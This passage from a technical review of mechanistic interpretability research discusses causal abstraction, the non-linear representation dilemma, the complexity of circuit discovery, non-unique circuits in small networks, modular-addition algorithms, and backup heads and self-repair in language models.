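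Kästner and Crook's larger aim is to explain how entire systems work so that they can predict failures on new inputs. They give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, and researchers could explain the mistake after finding neurons that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is strongest for entire systems, since a complete account of a large model might be far too long for anyone to use. But researchers found the neurons behind CLIP's mistake without such an account.

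Amodei is more optimistic still. He describes a circuit in which a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin", and says that such circuits show the steps in a model's thinking. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, a goal he calls an "MRI for AI". He also acknowledges that, as of April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions that "interact in complex ways". If those interactions are strong, tracing one circuit at a time will misrepresent decisions to which several contribute.

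Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are associated with a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. A similar tool for neural networks could therefore detect most of a model's problems, as Amodei hopes, without breaking any individual decision down into its causes.

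## What mathematics guarantees about breaking a network into steps

General arguments, including theorems that hold for every network in a broad class, cannot settle whether a trained network's decisions break down into steps. One such theorem guarantees that a breakdown into very simple steps always exists, but it applies equally to untrained networks.

### Simple steps for every efficient computation

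In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) argues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. This means that a graph of simple steps, each with at most three inputs, can compute it, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of bits of precision. The paper also lists GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, as an author, but the main argument mostly combines standard textbook results to get from a Turing machine to a Boolean circuit to a neural network.

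1. Round the function's inputs and outputs to a fixed number of bits, so that it becomes a finite map from bit strings to bit strings.
2. Take a Turing machine that computes this map. This is an idealised computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states.
3. Draw the tape once for every time step. Each cell's next symbol depends on only a few neighbouring symbols and the internal state, so a few logic gates with at most three inputs each can compute it. Together, these gates form a Boolean circuit. An efficient machine takes a polynomial number of steps, so the circuit has polynomial size.
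4. Replace every gate with a small group of artificial neurons. For two bits x and y, for example, "x and y" equals max(0, x + y − 1), which a single standard neuron can compute.

The finished network gives the function's value to within 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of output bits.

This shows that someone could construct such a network, but not that training would produce one. The theorem also covers every network that a computer can run efficiently, including one with random weights. Running a network already means doing a long list of two-input additions and multiplications, so a graph of simple steps exists, but people who believe in distributed computation doubt that a few larger, separable steps account for the answer.

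Even if each step in a graph has few inputs, every decision can have a huge number of causes. For example, a tree of 1,023 two-input gates can determine in ten layers whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. Each gate tests whether its two inputs differ. Reversing the output of any one gate reverses the final answer, so every decision depends on all 1,023 gates.

Some older results that Poggio cites are more informative about order. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that a three-layer network of moderate width can represent certain functions that a two-layer network cannot approximate without exponentially many neurons. A network of moderate size that computes one of these functions must therefore build its answer over several layers. But each layer could use all its neurons at once, and a language model's everyday tasks may not require such functions.

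Poggio also proves that even a simple next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function from a suitable dataset. But the dataset in the proof records the result of every gate, so the predictor learns the steps because the training data include them. Most text does not record how its writer arrived at each word.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

To show that a trained network uses particular steps, researchers have to compare it with a specific algorithm, using a formal relation called causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) builds on definitions of this relation by Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern, Atticus Geiger and others.

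An algorithm A is a graph without loops. It has input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes, which hold intermediate variables, and each node computes its value from the nodes that feed into it. An intervention fixes the value of a node and lets the rest of the algorithm run as usual. Experimenters can intervene on a network N in the same way, by fixing some of its activations. To compare the two, they need a map τ that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. A is an abstraction of N under τ if two conditions hold:

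- Every state of A is the translation of some state of N.
- Every permitted intervention on A has a counterpart in N with the same effect.

In the strictest version, each variable has its own set of neurons, with no overlap. This is often too strict, since networks tend to spread features over many neurons. The distributed version therefore applies an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, to a layer's activations h and assigns each variable its own group of the resulting coordinates. If φ is a rotation, for instance, a variable can correspond to a direction that involves every neuron in the layer.

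An interchange intervention is activation patching in these new coordinates. The coordinates assigned to a variable v take their values from a source input s while the network runs on a base input b, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into ordinary activations:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h(b)), with the coordinates for v taken from φ(h(s)))

In one example task, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "true" if the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One possible algorithm compares the items in each pair, stores the two results as intermediate variables, and then checks whether they agree.

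| Run | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, B | yes | yes | true |
| Source: A, B, C, D | no | no | true |
| Base, with the first variable taken from the source | no | yes | false |

The correct answer for both inputs is "true". If the network follows this algorithm and the chosen coordinates hold the result of the first comparison, copying them from the source into the base should change the output to "false". If the coordinates held only the final answer, the output would remain "true". The intervention can therefore distinguish coordinates that hold an intermediate result from those that hold only the final answer.

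Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes:

IIA = share of test pairs (b, s) for which N(b, v ← s) = A(b, v ← s)

Here N(b, v ← s) is the network's top answer to b when v takes its value from s, and A(b, v ← s) is the algorithm's answer under the same intervention. A test can also intervene on several variables at once, taking each value from a different source. Researchers usually find φ by distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues. They fix the number of coordinates for each variable, then train φ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after interventions match the algorithm's. They measure IIA on held-out pairs.

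A perfect score means little if the algorithm is too simple. An algorithm with no inner variables goes from the input to the answer in one step, so there is no intermediate value to exchange, and any network that solves the task satisfies the definition. The definition is almost as easy to satisfy if one variable takes up a whole layer. Replacing the layer's entire state on input b with its state on input s makes the network answer as it would have answered s, because later layers depend only on that state. We could therefore describe any 30-layer network as a chain of 30 steps and get a perfect score without separating anything within a layer.

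### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of a distributed abstraction requires φ to be invertible but doesn't limit how complicated it can be. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without such a limit and under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
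2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

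Under the second assumption, a layer's activations determine the input, and therefore every variable that an algorithm could compute from it. An arbitrary φ can compute those variables itself and give each its own coordinate. Interventions then mix coordinates from different inputs into states that the network may never produce by itself, but φ⁻¹ can map each mixture to an activation from which the later layers will produce the required answer. Such an activation is always available, because there are only countably many mixtures and uncountably many activations lead to each answer.

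Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, because φ needs perfect information about both the activations and the rest of the network. They consider the assumptions reasonable but not universally true. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, but the proof uses exact real numbers, which computers round.

Their experiments tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They compared identity maps, which assign variables to actual neurons, with linear maps and with non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was over 99% accurate. With non-linear maps, the two-comparison algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer. With linear maps, it fitted much less well in the third layer than in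 earlier ones, and a researcher using only those maps might have concluded that the comparisons take place early in the network. Even in an untrained network, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

A more worrying experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first formula's variables in its second layer and another to encode the second formula's variables there. With linear maps, the correct algorithm fitted that layer perfectly, while the wrong one had an IIA of about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, this difference almost disappeared, so a researcher using them could not have told which algorithm each network had learned.

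They found similar results in language models. For indirect object identification, their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the second name mentioned is the recipient. They tested it on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps fit the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

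The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. They probably score highly because φ⁻¹ determines which activations the later layers receive. A sufficiently complex map can therefore make the model produce an answer that it could not have reached by itself, and the high score then reflects what the map has learned.

Some algorithms were harder to match in practice. One candidate for the task with two pairs stores the first item as its inner variable. Its IIA stayed at around 50%, about chance, with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it matched over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the training data. A suitable map may exist but be too complicated for such a small network to represent.

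### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with known algorithms, linear maps distinguished the right formula from the wrong one. In the largest Pythia model, their fit improved roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map fitted almost perfectly before training began. Sutter and colleagues say this might suggest that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they cannot formally justify the inference.

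Restricting φ to linear maps could miss steps that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can capture a whole circle by assigning two or more coordinates to one variable, so these examples are less damaging than they may seem. But nobody has shown that every variable a network uses can be isolated linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may overlook real steps if they allow only linear maps, but can find steps that are not there if they allow any map.

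Another response is to test the map on inputs that differ more from those used to train it. In the main experiment with Pythia, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for testing, they could no longer find a good fit in the untrained model. In the trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and linear ones reasonably well. The earlier success with the untrained model therefore probably depended on the map having learned particular names.

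This makes a stricter test on new inputs worth running, but it would not solve the problem completely. In the experiment with the two formulas, non-linear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm when tested on new random vectors. New inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to calculate the algorithm's variables itself.

Reporting how complex the map φ has to be may be more informative. A simple map that works is better evidence for a causal chain than a complex one, because it leaves more of the calculation to the network. In the largest Pythia model, one- and two-layer maps did not fit perfectly at the start of training but eventually did. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues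 expect the same trade-off here and recommend deciding case by case.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise argue that matching a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses it. They note that one network can match several algorithms, and exhaustive counts in small networks provide concrete examples. Their method tests whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying the algorithm. It creates variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then checks whether the two sets of variants can be distinguished by the similarity of their internal representations. A score of 1 means they cannot.

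They first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to detect whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. The sorting programs scored an average of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. This is encouraging, but the method measures how well a linear transformation converts one network's representations into the other's, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks encode information.

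### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a decision has a short causal chain, researchers have to find it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) different sets. Nobody could test them all, but a faster method might find the chain without doing so. Computational complexity theory studies whether such a method can exist.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports a proof that finding a circuit sufficient for a behaviour is intractable even with full access to the network. It also proves that the task is inapproximable, so accepting a nearly correct solution does not make it tractable. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that networks might implement their capabilities through small circuits,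 and argues that researchers had been designing search methods without knowing how hard the underlying questions are. Sun and Toneva cite this work for the claim that mechanistic interpretability is computationally prohibitive on larger models.

Poggio's construction helps explain this difficulty. A neural network can imitate any Boolean circuit, so a method that answers a question about every network must also answer it for every Boolean circuit. Suppose someone claims that a network always outputs 0, so that an empty circuit reproduces its behaviour. Refuting this requires finding an input for which the network outputs 1. For Boolean circuits, this is the satisfiability problem, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers who check a circuit on a few hundred prompts avoid this problem, but they give up any guarantee about the remaining inputs.

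Small circuits may still exist even where these results show that they are hard to find, just as the product of two 300-digit primes has exactly two prime factors however long it would take to find them. The networks people actually train may also be easier to analyse than the worst case. If the contributions of GPT-2 small's heads to a margin added up, 144 single ablations would measure them all, and the smallest set of heads that reached a given margin would consist of the largest contributors. Interactions between heads rule out this shortcut, so the search is likely to be easiest in networks whose parts are separable.

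Failure to find a small circuit is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the search method tests components one at a time. A method that does find a small circuit may still have missed a smaller or quite different one. Researchers can still prove some properties of a circuit once they have found it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents circuits with certified robustness to patching. Some of these circuits are in ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, that sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories.

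## Small networks in which every possible explanation can be counted

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, but a computer can test every circuit in a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual tests for a good explanation ever identify just one. They trained MLPs to compute logic gates, then searched each network for every circuit and algorithm that passed the tests, and nearly always found many.

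### The XOR network

The main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. The network has two input units, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. Its 18 connections can form 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different subsets.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues automated this approach.

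1. Delete everything outside a candidate circuit and run what is left as a network of its own. Keep the circuit if it gets every answer right.
2. Go through its neurons layer by layer. For each one, look for a threshold that splits its activations into 0s and 1s in the same way as some logic gate applied to the neurons that feed into it.
3. If several gates fit, follow up each option separately. Every complete assignment of gates to neurons counts as one reading of the circuit.

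They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. XOR, for example, can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", which has two intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues accepted a mapping from variables to neurons only if it passed every interchange intervention. They tried just two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each formula. "Minimal" means the count leaves out mappings that another perfect mapping already covers.

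### How one circuit gets many readings

Méloux and colleagues published more detail about another XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. They list all 24 readings of one of these circuits. The listed thresholds imply that its first neuron has three levels of activation: high when both inputs are 0, intermediate when they differ, and low when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is about 0, and "neither" if it is 0.32. Both readings are consistent because the activation depends on how many inputs are 1, which can be zero, one or two, while the search only allows variables with two values. Allowing three values would remove the need to choose between the two readings.

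Some of the other readings differ even less. If the first neuron is read as "not both" and the second as "neither", the second can never be 1 while the first is 0. A later neuron that computes "first or second" differs from one that copies the first only in that impossible case, yet the list includes the two as separate readings. If we merge the readings that agree at every neuron on all four inputs, the 24 become six.

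The mappings include similar duplicates. Of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues considered, four fitted this second network, with a total of 12 mappings. The four formulas form two pairs. The formulas in each pair use the same neurons and differ only in which values are labelled 0 and 1, so only six mappings differ in more than labelling. Some of the remaining differences are in which neuron represents a variable. For example, either of two neurons can represent "A or B".

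The largest totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations, but removing these duplicates still leaves more than one. The totals also omit some explanations, because the circuit-first search did not consider gates whose values depend on several neurons together.

### Wider networks and harder tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no explanation. The circuit figures are also lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

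Training a network on several gates at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then did not change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected that a network trained on more tasks would use its activations more efficiently, leaving less room for redundancy. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but they are also vastly larger.

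Changing the training process did not remove the ambiguity. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but increased the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of mappings hardly changed. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations, so training can't be the only cause of the ambiguity.

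Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, so they searched the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so the full network also has at least 3,209 valid circuits. However, these may differ only in the last few neurons. The result shows that a network with over 100,000 weights can lack a unique circuit, but it reveals little about how ambiguous most of that network is.

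### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Of the four requirements for a causal chain, these results count against identifiability, because there are too many candidate chains. Each candidate is an ordered series of a few gates, so the results do not show that the networks' decisions came from very many small contributions.

Redundancy is one reason a network can have several faithful explanations. If two parts are interchangeable, a circuit containing either one reproduces the network's output perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that preferring the smallest circuit cannot settle which part to include, but that a better test, which forces nodes to chosen values, can identify a single circuit. In its example, two nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If an experimenter forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs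 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the output when either node is forced.

This works because we know in advance which interventions separate the candidates. In larger networks, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and the paper calls finding suitable interventions an open problem. The 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed a test based on interventions.

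The meaning of "smallest" can also be unclear. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit using a network whose output is the XOR of five signals: x₂, two copies of x₁, and two copies of "x₁ XOR x₂". The copies cancel, so the output equals x₂. The signal x₂ is therefore enough by itself. One copy of x₁ combined with one copy of "x₁ XOR x₂" is also enough, and neither can be removed. A third circuit combines x₂ with both copies of x₁. Removing any one of its three signals breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the output correct. A search that deletes one part at a time could stop at any of these circuits.

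Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that serves the purpose. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This position is reasonable for an engineer but less satisfying for anyone who wants to know which neurons were responsible for a decision, because the rival circuits include different ones.

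Méloux and colleagues doubt that people who want a unique explanation can get one just by choosing the sparsest circuit. Doing so did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra node seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's lower-level states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria at once.

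They also warn that their networks and tasks differ drastically from language models, which may not have the same problem. But they think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends exhaustive testing to selected groups of neurons in such models.

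### Modular addition as an apparent success

Small networks had earlier provided some of the best evidence that researchers can recover a network's algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. "Grokking" is when a network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

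They concluded that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, as the hand of a clock does.

1. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), a position on a circle, for several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
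3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores leaves it well below the correct answer.

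The main network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits substantially increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also identified ten directions in the MLP layer, two for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

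This is strong evidence for a causal chain, because the steps are in order and the frequencies make separate contributions that add up. Whether the chain has few parts depends on whether we count directions or neurons. Ten directions carried almost everything that mattered, but 433 of the layer's 512 neurons closely followed one of the five frequencies, so most of the neurons took part.

### Clocks and pizzas

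Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in four more training runs, with different frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then showed that small changes to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they held the attention weights constant, the network still placed numbers on a circle, but it found the midpoint between the two numbers and determined which "slice" of the disc contained it. This algorithm, which they call the Pizza, only has to take absolute values, which is easy for standard neurons, rather than multiply its inputs.

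The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are different. This appears as an extra factor in the scores:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle, and the network with constant attention was. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in its embedding, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. It was running several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel, each compensating for the others' errors.

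Zhong and colleagues' result differs from the ambiguity in the XOR network because separate networks had learned separate algorithms, which could be distinguished by measurement. Researchers can therefore sometimes rule out a plausible rival explanation, if someone has thought of it. However, by a fairly strict measure, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms in the rest for future work.

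Two 2025 papers have tried to unify these findings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a single, more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* derives equations in which the Pizza network's discs are a flattened version of a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) that another architecture learns. If this is right, the Clock and the Pizza are variants of one method, and whether they count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. The analysis covers only modular addition.

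Modular multiplication also shows that whether a network seems to split into distinct parts can depend on how those parts are defined. Earlier analyses suggested that networks multiply using all the frequencies at once, which looked like distributed computation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. When the modulus is prime, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses frequencies defined over the exponents, the embedding is sparse and the neurons fall into clear groups.

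### Networks built from known programs

In all these cases, researchers had to infer the algorithm from a trained network. *Tracr* (2023) instead presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then apply a circuit-finding method to the transformer and check whether it recovers the program's steps. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled transformers.

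A method that works on Tracr networks could fail on ordinary ones if it depends on cleanly separated parts. As *InterpBench* (2024) points out, most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. *InterpBench* instead trains networks to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained transformers. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used the same procedure on 30 more programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile, leaving eight.

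Researchers can use these networks to detect when a method misses a causal chain or reports parts that play no role in it. But the designers put the chains there, so these tests cannot show that ordinary training produces them. The counts from the XOR network also suggest that the scoring can penalise a valid answer. If a built network has several circuits that reproduce its behaviour equally well, a method could find one of them and still lose marks because it differs from the circuit the designers had in mind.

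## What happens when parts of a language model are removed

Nobody designs a circuit into an ordinary language model, so researchers have to infer one by removing and replacing parts. The standard example of a causal chain in a language model is the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their work was also early evidence that removing one part can change what the others do.

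### The indirect object identification circuit

The model could complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues attributed these steps to groups of attention heads that act in order.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position to the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. They rely on previous token heads, which record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came just before it.
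2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) in layers 7 and 8 pick up this information and make later heads attend less to "John".
3. Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The team found these heads with path patching, working backwards from the output. They looked first for heads that directly affect the margin, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on. This tests the links between the steps as well as the steps. For example, giving the first group of heads a false position for "John" lowered the margin at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect, so the first group matters mostly because of the position it passes on.

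If the proposed chain is right, the model rules out repeated names and should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model's average margin in favor of the correct name fell from 3.55 to 1.23 nats. It preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John caused no such problem. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

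The whole circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the full model's margin when the team ablated all the other heads but left every MLP layer in place. The model could still perform the task without any single MLP after the first, but not when the team removed all of those MLPs together, so the decision depends on more than the 26 heads.

### The backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads had begun to write the correct name. The team called them backup name mover heads and included them in the circuit. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names equally or mostly to John.

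The circuit still failed the team's hardest test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model. Random selections of heads passed. But when the team searched for the most damaging selections, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 nats apart, which is 87% of the original margin. These selections mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. (Other researchers have since found rival circuits for the same task.)

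A standard search would probably have missed the backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. The growth is zero if a head acts independently of the name movers.

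On the prompts tested, removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. The ranking placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

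### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

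"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it, making the total effect at least as large.

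Two responses accounted for the difference. In the paper's examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution after the removal, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of what the removal had taken away.

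Removing an entire layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text instead of one type of prompt. They define self-repair as the part of the expected loss that does not occur:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. A model might compensate almost fully for a head's removal on one token and barely at all on the next. Occasionally, removing a head improved the prediction.

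Some of this repair comes from rescaling and needs no backup component. A transformer divides the final residual stream by its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

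Individual neurons in the last MLP layer also made up for some of the effect lost when an attention head was removed. These neurons had been partly cancelling the head's output, and they cancelled less once the head was gone. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In one smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

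Self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher building a circuit only has to decide whether each component belongs in it. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides much of their effect. Components near the cut-off for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified.

### Whether repair is a response to damage

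A backup that switches on only after damage plays no part in the original decision, so an account of the intact model can leave it out. The account does have to include a neuron that was already opposing the answer, because that neuron was part of the original decision. Removing the component it opposes reduces that opposition.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair is of the second kind. They tested four instruction-tuned models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on pairs of statements that differed only in a detail that determined whether they were true, and asked the models to judge them true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons with a large effect on the answer. They then gradually moved these neurons' values from their levels for one statement towards their levels for the other, and measured how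 much each of a set of later components contributed.

As the core's signal dropped, the other components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line, as if each responded to the core with a fixed strength. A dormant backup would have done nothing until the signal had dropped far enough, then switched on. Lines fitted to three settings predicted others in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a clear response, and 52 of those worked against the core. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of each model. In the circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

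The experiment is also relevant to how few parts a decision has. Giving the one or two core neurons their values from the opposite statement reduced the models' overall preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%, which is a large effect for so few neurons. But the swap both removes the neurons' support for the right verdict and makes them support the wrong one. Neutralising them would probably reduce the preference less, perhaps by about half as much if the response is linear.

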